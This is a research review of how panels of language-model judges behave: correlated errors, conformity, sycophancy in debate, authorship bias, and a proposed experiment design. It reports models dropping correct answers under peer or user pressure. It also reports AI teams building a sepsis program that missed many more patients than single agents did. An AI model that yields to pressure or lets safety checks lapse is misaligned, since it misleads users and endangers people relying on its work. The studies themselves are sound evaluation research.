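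Suppose nine models split five to four over the parking essay. Several of them will probably be easy to persuade, and the majority flips if just one of the five changes sides. If all nine agree, five must change sides to flip it. An objection that overturns a five-to-four majority may therefore be no better than one that fails to overturn a unanimous one. A fairer comparison of objections would use claims on which the panel started with similar splits.

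### How many votes a panel is worth

The jury theorem assumes independent errors, but models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli's nine judges came from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. They read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. Kohli counted a verdict as an error if it differed from the most common answer among 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391.

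For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the *effective number of votes* is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this is

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18.

Averaging the nine verdicts therefore reduces random error about as much as averaging those of two independent judges. Adding judges helps very little, because the equivalent number of independent judges approaches a limit of 1/*r*, or about 2.6, as the panel grows. Five judges are already equivalent to 1.95 independent ones. Reducing the correlation would help more, since nine judges with a correlation of 0.20 would be equivalent to 3.5 independent ones.

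Choosing models from different companies made little difference. The average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.44 when they came from the same company and 0.39 when they came from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. It also fell to 1.94 when all nine judges reasoned step by step before answering.

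Unanimous verdicts were still more accurate than split ones. The nine judges all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, compared with 63.1% of the rest. But if their errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time, not 9.1%.

The same reasoning applies to a panel's response to a critique. Suppose each judge rejects 80% of weak objections and 40% of sound ones. One rejection then doubles the odds that the objection is weak, and nine independent rejections multiply them by 2⁹, or 512. If the nine judges are worth only 2.18 independent votes, the factor is roughly 2²·¹⁸, or 4.5. A reader who started at even odds should then be about 82% sure that the objection is weak, instead of 99.8% sure. Agreement among nine models is therefore weaker evidence than nine independent judgments, whether they reject the critique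 or accept it, because they may all have missed the same strong point or been persuaded by the same polished wording.

The figure of 2.18 comes from errors on one kind of task. Kohli found similar values on two other sets of questions about short texts (2.35 and 2.48) and on a test of choosing the better of two chatbot replies (1.99). But these tasks also had fixed options and an answer key, and the key for the sentence pairs is disputable. Where human annotators split almost evenly, nine models that chose the less popular answer may have shared a reasonable reading rather than a mistake. Disputable answers can't explain the whole result, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

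Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the three sets of questions about texts. But the answer key came from the same pool of people, so an error that most of them shared would count as the right answer. The comparison may therefore make people look more independent than they are.

The effective number could be lower or higher for opinions. On AI consciousness, agreement among models trained to express uncertainty may be worth little more than one vote. Models may differ more on parking policy, which developers have less reason to address in training. Researchers can measure how often models' opinions coincide, but without an answer key they can't tell whether the models agree because they share a bias or because the claim is plainly right.

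### Disagreement on everyday claims

Models with correlated errors can still disagree often. At least one of Kohli's judges dissented on 68% of the items. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026), a study by the fact-checking company Lenz, found a similar rate on claims from the company's users. The researchers asked five models with web search to rate 1,000 claims as true, mostly true, mixed, mostly false or false. All five gave a usable verdict on 997 claims, and they disagreed to some extent on 63% of those. On 11%, no three models gave the same verdict.

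Most of these disagreements were small. On 40% of the claims, the two most distant verdicts were one label apart, such as "true" and "mostly true". They were two or more labels apart on 23% and at opposite ends of the scale on 3%.

The labels also overlap. The instructions defined "mostly true" as largely accurate with minor caveats or omissions, and "mixed" as having both accurate and inaccurate elements. A claim with one small error could fit either. When the majority label was "true" or "false", all five models agreed about half the time, but when it was one of the three middle labels, they all agreed only 5–11% of the time. This could be because those claims were harder or because the models use the scale differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 60% of claims "true" and 7% "mostly true", while Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research rated 32% "true" and 28% "mostly true". Two models that identify the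 same minor flaw in the parking essay could likewise rate it differently.

Jordanov and colleagues asked each model only once about each claim, so some disagreements may be due to chance. They also had no answer key, so they measured disagreement, not accuracy. Jordanov is chief executive of Lenz, a fact-checking company that may benefit from evidence that people shouldn't rely on a single chatbot.

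Low stated confidence is another warning sign. When all five models rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10, their verdicts were two or more labels apart on 3% of claims. When at least one model rated its confidence at 6 or lower, they were that far apart on 54%. But the models used the confidence scale differently, so the same rating from two models may not mean the same thing.

### When judges read one another

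The judges in these two studies answered separately. If judges can read one another's answers first, a later verdict may repeat an earlier one. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested this with BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. A model answered each question alone, then again after six scripted peers had all chosen the same option without giving reasons.

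Five large models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, sometimes answered a question correctly alone but got it wrong after seeing their peers' answers. When the peers gave a wrong answer, this happened on 23.5% of questions on average. The figure rose to 31.3% when the peers had answered correctly in earlier rounds. When the peers had been wrong in earlier rounds but now gave the right answer, the models abandoned that answer 47.2% of the time. In this last case the models moved away from the group instead of conforming to it, so an unreliable panel member could discredit a sound objection by agreeing with it.

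Disagreement among the peers had mixed effects. In the third version, Llama 3 70B's error rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when only three of the six peers agreed. But a single dissenter raised Qwen2 72B's error rate in one version from 30.0% to 39.9%. Asking the models to double-check also had mixed effects. When previously reliable peers gave a wrong answer, it cut Llama 3 70B's error rate from 44.4% to 22.8% but raised Qwen2 72B's from 30.5% to 45.0%. These models are now old, and the larger ones in the study tended to be more independent, so current models may conform less.

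Real discussions also include reasons, which could help models correct one another. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested this with teams of ten copies of one small model. Each copy answered a question and then revised its answer twice, and the team's final answer was the most common one. In the debates, each copy read the other nine copies' answers and reasoning before each revision. In one control condition, each copy reviewed only its own answer, and in another, it read solutions to unrelated problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

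| Model and questions | One copy, no revision | Debate | Own answer only | Unrelated solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exam questions | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B, exam questions | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
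| Llama-3.1-8B, exam questions | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

The teams did better in every row when each copy reviewed only its own answer than when the copies debated, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Compared with a single answer, debate seems to help in four of the six rows. The first row uses all 1,017 problems, and the others use 100 each.

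Debate usually increased agreement even when it lowered accuracy. On the exam questions, an average of 90.1% of the Qwen copies gave the same answer after debating, compared with 81.7% after working alone. Agreement after discussion is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than the same level of agreement among judges that answered separately.

Reading the other copies' answers helped individual Qwen copies on balance. On the mathematics problems, they corrected 18.8% of their wrong answers and changed 6.9% of their right answers to wrong ones. The ratio of these rates is 2.7, and at about 60% accuracy any ratio above 1.5 is a net gain. But teams whose members worked alone were still more accurate in the end, so the corrections are not evidence that discussion was the better use of the extra attempts.

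Some teams also discarded right answers. On the mathematics problems, at least one Ministral copy had the right answer 53.0% of the time, but the team's final answer was right only 20.7% of the time. On the exam questions, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that these figures were 81.0% and 62.0%. That gap is weaker evidence of discarded answers, because the exam questions had four options and ten copies would often include the right one by luck.

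### Hiding who wrote which answer

One proposed remedy is to hide which answer is the model's own. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, had copies of the same model debate, with each copy reading one other's answer. When two copies disagreed, the researchers measured how often a copy adopted its peer's answer and how often it kept its own. They express the difference between these two rates as

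Δ = [(*a*ₚ − *a*ₒ) + (*w*ₚ − *w*ₒ)] / *T*,

where *a*ₚ and *a*ₒ are the model's prior support for the peer's answer and its own, *w*ₚ and *w*ₒ are the weights it gives to an answer because of who wrote it, and *T* is its total support for all the answers after the exchange.

Two copies of one model are equally likely to have produced either answer, so the first term should average zero across many disagreements. A persistent gap must then come from the second term, the weight given to authorship. For Qwen2.5-32B on a broad set of exam questions, the gap was 0.608 in favour of the peer's answer. It fell to 0.024 when Choi and colleagues removed the labels showing which answer was the model's own.

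Most of the four models tested favoured their peers' answers, though Mistral 7B favoured its own on a set of school mathematics problems. In the city experiment described earlier, by contrast, Gemma mostly kept its own answer when the authorship was visible. Removing the labels avoids both biases, but weighting answers equally doesn't make a model better at identifying the right one. In a panel of different models, hiding authorship could also remove useful information, since some judges may be more reliable than others.

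### When discussion helps

Discussion can help if models follow right answers more readily than wrong ones. In BenchForm, Weng and colleagues tested models with peers who gave the right answer and with peers who gave a wrong one. Qwen2 72B switched to the right answer on 56.1% of the questions it had got wrong alone, and switched to the peers' wrong answer on 28.9% of those it had got right. The much smaller Qwen2 7B followed its peers almost every time, whether they were right (98.7%) or wrong (95.3%), so a panel of such models would mostly repeat whatever the first speakers said.

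The make-up of the group also matters. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025), two or three copies of Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B debated for five rounds, sometimes with a separate judge that chose the final answer. Qwen alone answered 66.5% of the MMLU Pro exam questions correctly. Two Qwen copies scored about the same after debating (66.6%), but three reached 72.1%. Two Qwen copies and one Llama reached 73.0%, or 74.2% with a separate judge. Voting alone may account for part of the gain, because the comparison was with a single model and three answers can produce a useful majority without any discussion.

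On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, debate between two models lowered accuracy from about 85% to between 81% and 84%. Adding a judge raised it to 85–87%. The judge seems to have helped most when there were only two debaters, so no majority could settle a disagreement.

Yao, Shang and colleagues also measured how often debates failed when the models disagreed at the start and at least one of them was right. They counted a debate as a failure unless every model ended with the right answer. Without a judge, 55–86% of such debates between two models failed, as did 27–52% of those among three. The measure is strict, because a debate counts as a failure even if two of three models end up right and outvote the third.

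GPT-5-mini scored each reply for sycophancy, meaning how far it echoed the others without independent reasoning. Models with higher scores also tended to abandon right answers more often, with a correlation of 0.902. But a model that drops its own answer for another's will tend to score high on both measures, so the correlation is weak evidence about why it switched.

The researchers then instructed the debaters to be more agreeable or more independent, on an eight-level scale. Groups in which every model was highly agreeable usually did worst. The best groups often combined agreeable and independent models, perhaps because a debate needs some models that will disagree and others that will accept a correction. But in debates between Qwen and Llama on CommonsenseQA, the best result came when both were independent. The effects were also modest. Accuracy in that test ranged from 79.0% to 82.1%,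 and when researchers try dozens of combinations, some will look better by chance.

Teams that divide up a task have a further problem, because each member may leave an important check to someone else. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that teams of models can behave less safely than a single copy of the same model. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, a manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same Claude model, built a program to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the models had to choose between safety and cost.

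With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the program built by a single copy. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on this task but the smallest on a second task, building a news recommender.

Having the programmers review one another's work did not reliably help. A group chat partly closed the gap in the sepsis task for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, but it did not reliably help across tasks and models either. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and put one programmer in charge of meeting them, with authority to change any part of the program.

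Across the five models, single copies had an average advantage of 24 points in the sepsis task. This shrank to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any member had tested the whole program, noticed that it missed patients and tried to fix it. The result supports their explanation that responsibility had become too diffuse, though that explanation fitted the news recommender less well.

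These teams built software and wrote business proposals rather than giving opinions, and all the models were Claude. But a panel that discusses a critique could fail in a similar way. If an objection to the parking essay cites a survey, each judge may assume that another has checked that the survey exists. Assigning that check to one judge would address this, and collecting every judge's first rating before the discussion would preserve the independent opinions that discussion tends to erase.

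## An experiment that would tell persuasion from noise and deference

A test that could show why a critique changed a panel's verdicts would also start by collecting each model's rating before any discussion. Researchers have run most of the other steps, but in separate experiments. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to combining them. The researchers had copies of GPT-4o answer exam questions, then answer again under three parallel conditions: alone, after seeing the other copies' answers, and after seeing those answers with reasoning. A fuller test would also compare good and bad arguments for the same conclusion.

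### First verdicts and repetition

Each model reads the claim alone in a new session and gives a verdict and a rating from 0 to 100. The experimenter keeps the wording and layout of the question the same throughout, because small differences can change a model's answer. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, moved an instruction about answer format from the user's objection to the original question, with slight changes in wording. On the same 36 questions, one small model then abandoned correct answers 19.0 percentage points more often and another 7.8 points less often.

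The experimenter then repeats the same question in more new sessions to measure chance variation. When Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same science questions three times, 22.4% of the pairs of answers disagreed. Every condition also needs the same request. Given a fixed earlier answer, GPT-4o changed it 8.8% of the time when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

### Five kinds of added text

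For each model, the experimenter assigns every claim at random to one of five additions, which the model reads alongside the claim in a new session:

- neutral text as long as the critiques
- a sound critique
- an unsound critique that is equally fluent
- a bare contrary verdict, such as "This claim is wrong"
- a defence of the claim

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, show why an experiment needs separate conditions for neutral text and bare verdicts. The six small open-weight models they tested abandoned 10.3% of correct answers when asked to double-check and 19.7% after six lines of neutral reminders. Six repetitions of a wrong answer, with no speaker and no reasons, raised the figure to 66.5%. Attributing the answer to a panel of expert professors raised it only to 79.4%. Without the no-speaker condition for comparison, most of the effect of the repeated answer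 would have looked like deference to experts.

Text on an unrelated subject is a risky choice for the neutral condition. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge answers to questions about images. An explanation taken from a different question made all 14 more likely to reject the answer, while generic filler had only a small effect.

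The experimenter can make the two critiques equally fluent by writing the sound one first and then introducing an error into a copy of it. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) used language models to add one type of error at a time to accurate human critiques. An unsound critique can still look expert. In an example from *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a reviewing model cited a real geometric theorem to reject a correct answer of 17, and the solver changed its answer to 7.

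The defence is included so that the added text does not always oppose the claim. But it does oppose the initial opinion of a judge that rejected the claim, so the experimenter should analyse judges that first agreed separately from those that first disagreed.

### Source labels and a reading check

The experimenter assigns source labels independently of the text, so that the same critique is unlabelled in some sessions and attributed to another LLM or an expert in others. Some labels should also include a track record, because a test that varied only job titles could miss much of the source's effect. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, varied a source's status, its record and the quality of its argument separately. In three open-weight models, replacing a member of the public with a professor shifted the log-odds toward the source's answer by 0.01 to 0.79, while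 replacing a poor record with a strong one shifted them by 0.56 to 1.91.

After giving its verdict, each model restates the objection and identifies the part of the claim that the objection disputes. This comprehension check comes afterwards so that it can't influence the verdict. The main comparison should still include models that fail the check, because excluding models after they have read the text would undo the random assignment.

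A model that passes the check has understood the objection, but the objection may not have caused the change. Batra and colleagues made models answer immediately after reading other models' messages, before they could write any reasoning. Among the answers that changed, 48.5–65.4% already matched the final answer at that point, compared with 12.6–35.4% when models revised without seeing any messages. Many of the written explanations therefore came after the decision. A model can also register an objection without changing its answer. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), models that faced forced opposition reported leaning toward disagreement in 76.0% of cases but changed their chosen option in 7.7%, compared with 6.4% without forced opposition.

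### What each comparison tests

The table applies to judges that initially agreed with the claim. The last row requires an extra condition in which some models receive the critique as a reply to their own verdict.

| Comparison | View it tests | Result that would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound critique and neutral text | Models yield too easily | The two reverse about equally many verdicts |
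| Defence and neutral text | Models yield too easily, even to comments that support them | The defence reverses no more verdicts than neutral text |
| Sound critique and neutral text | Models resist sound criticism | Sound critiques reverse most verdicts on claims they refute |
| Sound critique and bare contrary verdict | Source and setting matter more than content | Reasons add many reversals |
| Same critique under different labels | Source matters more than content | Labels matter less than the critique's soundness |
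| Same critique beside the claim and as a reply | Setting matters more than content | The setting matters less than the critique's soundness |

A low reversal rate after unsound critiques is reassuring only if the rate after sound ones is high. Shapira and colleagues and *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) both found that models that are more resistant to pressure often accept fewer valid corrections.

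### A worked example

Suppose a panel reverses 4% of its verdicts when the question is repeated, 6% after neutral text, 20% after a sound critique and 16% after an equally fluent but unsound one. Compared with neutral text, the sound critique adds 14 points and the unsound one adds 10, so only 4 of the sound critique's 14 points reflect the quality of its argument.

The 10 points support the view that models yield too easily. The 80% of verdicts that didn't change after a sound critique may also support the view that models resist, but only if the critiques were strong enough to refute the claims. If an expert label then raised both reversal rates by 12 points, the label would have three times the effect of the critique's quality.

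Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's general readiness to accept an answer from its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The same method can separate readiness to reverse from the ability to recognise a good critique. That ability is

*d*′ = *z*(reversal rate after sound critiques) − *z*(reversal rate after unsound critiques),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve. For the invented panel, *d*′ is −0.84 − (−0.99) = 0.15, where zero means no ability to tell the critiques apart. A panel that reversed 60% of verdicts after sound critiques and 6% after unsound ones would score 1.81.

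Overall accuracy can hide changes in how judges respond, as Cai and colleagues' results show. Plausible explanations lowered the share of wrong answers their judges rejected by 12.5–13.8 percentage points, but accuracy fell by less than two points because the judges also accepted more right answers. Average *d*′ did not clearly change.

A small experiment could easily miss a 4-point difference. With 200 independent verdicts after each type of critique, an observed difference of 4 points would have a 95% confidence interval of about −3.5 to 11.5 points. Having an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size would require about 1,440 verdicts after each type. Because models share errors, adding claims would help more than adding models. A real 4-point difference would still not show that the reversals made the panel more accurate, because that depends on the break-even ratio.

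### Planting errors in critiques of contested claims

Even when a claim is contested, some points in a critique of it are plainly valid or invalid. A critique of the parking essay might make two fair points, misquote one of the essay's figures and draw a conclusion that its evidence does not support. Before giving an overall opinion, each judge marks every point as valid, invalid or impossible to settle from the text. The experimenter scores how often each judge accepts the valid points and rejects the planted errors.

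*Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) allowed its checking model to call a reviewer's criticism refuted only if the model quoted at least eight consecutive words from the reviewed paper and a program confirmed that the quotation was there. The same rule would stop a judge from dismissing an objection by inventing a passage in the essay.

The overall rating then shows whether the judge acted on its own assessment of the points. Suppose a critique made of valid points lowers the judge's rating by 10 out of 100, and a critique made only of points the judge marked invalid lowers it by 8. In that case, the judge recognised the errors but deferred to the critic anyway. Because marking each point may make the judge more careful, it should give only an overall rating in half of the sessions.

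Moral benchmarks with an answer key are a weaker alternative to planted errors. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or a majority favoured an answer. On factual questions, the models corrected wrong answers more readily than they abandoned right ones, with an average ratio of 1.58. On moral questions, the ratio was 1.04. They conclude that models follow moral pressure regardless of its direction. However, the models' first answers to the two-option moral questions matched the key only 50.3% of the time, so a ratio near 1 could also mean that the key had little to do with how the models judged the questions. Planted errors avoid this problem because a misquoted figure is wrong whatever the judge's values, but they do not test how well a judge weighs drivers' convenience against cheaper housing.

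### What the judge must be shown

A judge may reject a valid point because it cannot see the evidence. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), models read short excerpts of student essays and assessed comments on those essays. They rejected some comments that correctly identified contradictions visible only in the full essay.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how well judges detect errors with and without the source material. In one case, an assistant retrieved three passages about adding a second floor to a house, then said it could not determine the cost from them. A judge that saw only this answer found no error in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, one of which gave a price range, it flagged the mistake. On 1,100 factual claims, three judges scored 0.565–0.587 without the source document and 0.775–0.795 with it, where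 0.5 is chance. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but its extra capability did not make up for the missing document.

Material missing from the judge's view did more damage when another model acted on the judge's feedback. Kumar and colleagues had models revise 1,080 responses to instructions containing requirements that a program could check. The responses met 84% of the requirements at first. After feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions, they met 70%, compared with 87% when the models were only told to revise. With the judge's feedback, the models fixed 90 failures but broke 331 requirements they had already met. In a smaller test with three rounds of feedback, the share of requirements met fell each round, from 85.1% to 68.3% overall.

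Few deployed judges would lack the instructions altogether, so a more realistic test showed the judge the question and answer but not the source. Accuracy fell from 77% to 73%, close to the 74% reached when the models were only told to revise.

All three authors work at a company, Hosho. Of the 81 predictions they tested, only 32 met the numerical standard set beforehand, though the results went in the predicted direction for 50. They recorded the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot confirm the dates. The prediction that feedback from an uninformed judge would do harm held, and a later test with a second judge model gave similar results.

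For the parking essay, the critic and the judges should therefore all see the full text and any survey that either side cites. But extra material can increase false alarms. An unrelated document of the same length as the source raised them from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. On news summaries, where many versions are acceptable, the judge flagged 31% of sound sentences when it had only the article and 70% when it also had a correct reference summary, so an experimenter should not show judges a model verdict on a contested claim.

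### Results for each model and claim

Suppose five models rate the parking essay 4, 4, 3, 2 and 2 out of 5 before a critique and 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 after it. The mean is 3 both times, although four models have changed sides. Similar cancellation occurred when Hao and colleagues added generic text to a bare assertion of a wrong answer. The addition made GPT-4o adopt the answer 13.4 points more often and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 12.0 points less often, for an average change of less than one point.

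Models can also differ in whether their changes are improvements. When a user disagreed fairly confidently on arithmetic questions in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 points more often than right ones, often after redoing the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. A combined reversal rate would count Sonnet's corrections and Haiku's mistakes the same way.

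Results for each claim matter because a critique has more effect where a model was already undecided. On moral questions in the same study, the opposing opinion changed verdicts about 40 percentage points more often where a model's own repeated answers had been divided than where they had been unanimous. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 25.5 points over all the questions and 91.7 points on the ten where it was most divided. A critique could therefore seem more persuasive just because the experimenter chose claims on which the models were unsure.

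One verdict per claim is not enough to estimate these differences. The experimenter can show each model the same claim with each of the five additions in a separate session, and repeat each session several times. *Who Flips?* (2026) similarly compared arguments of different lengths and attributions on the same questions.
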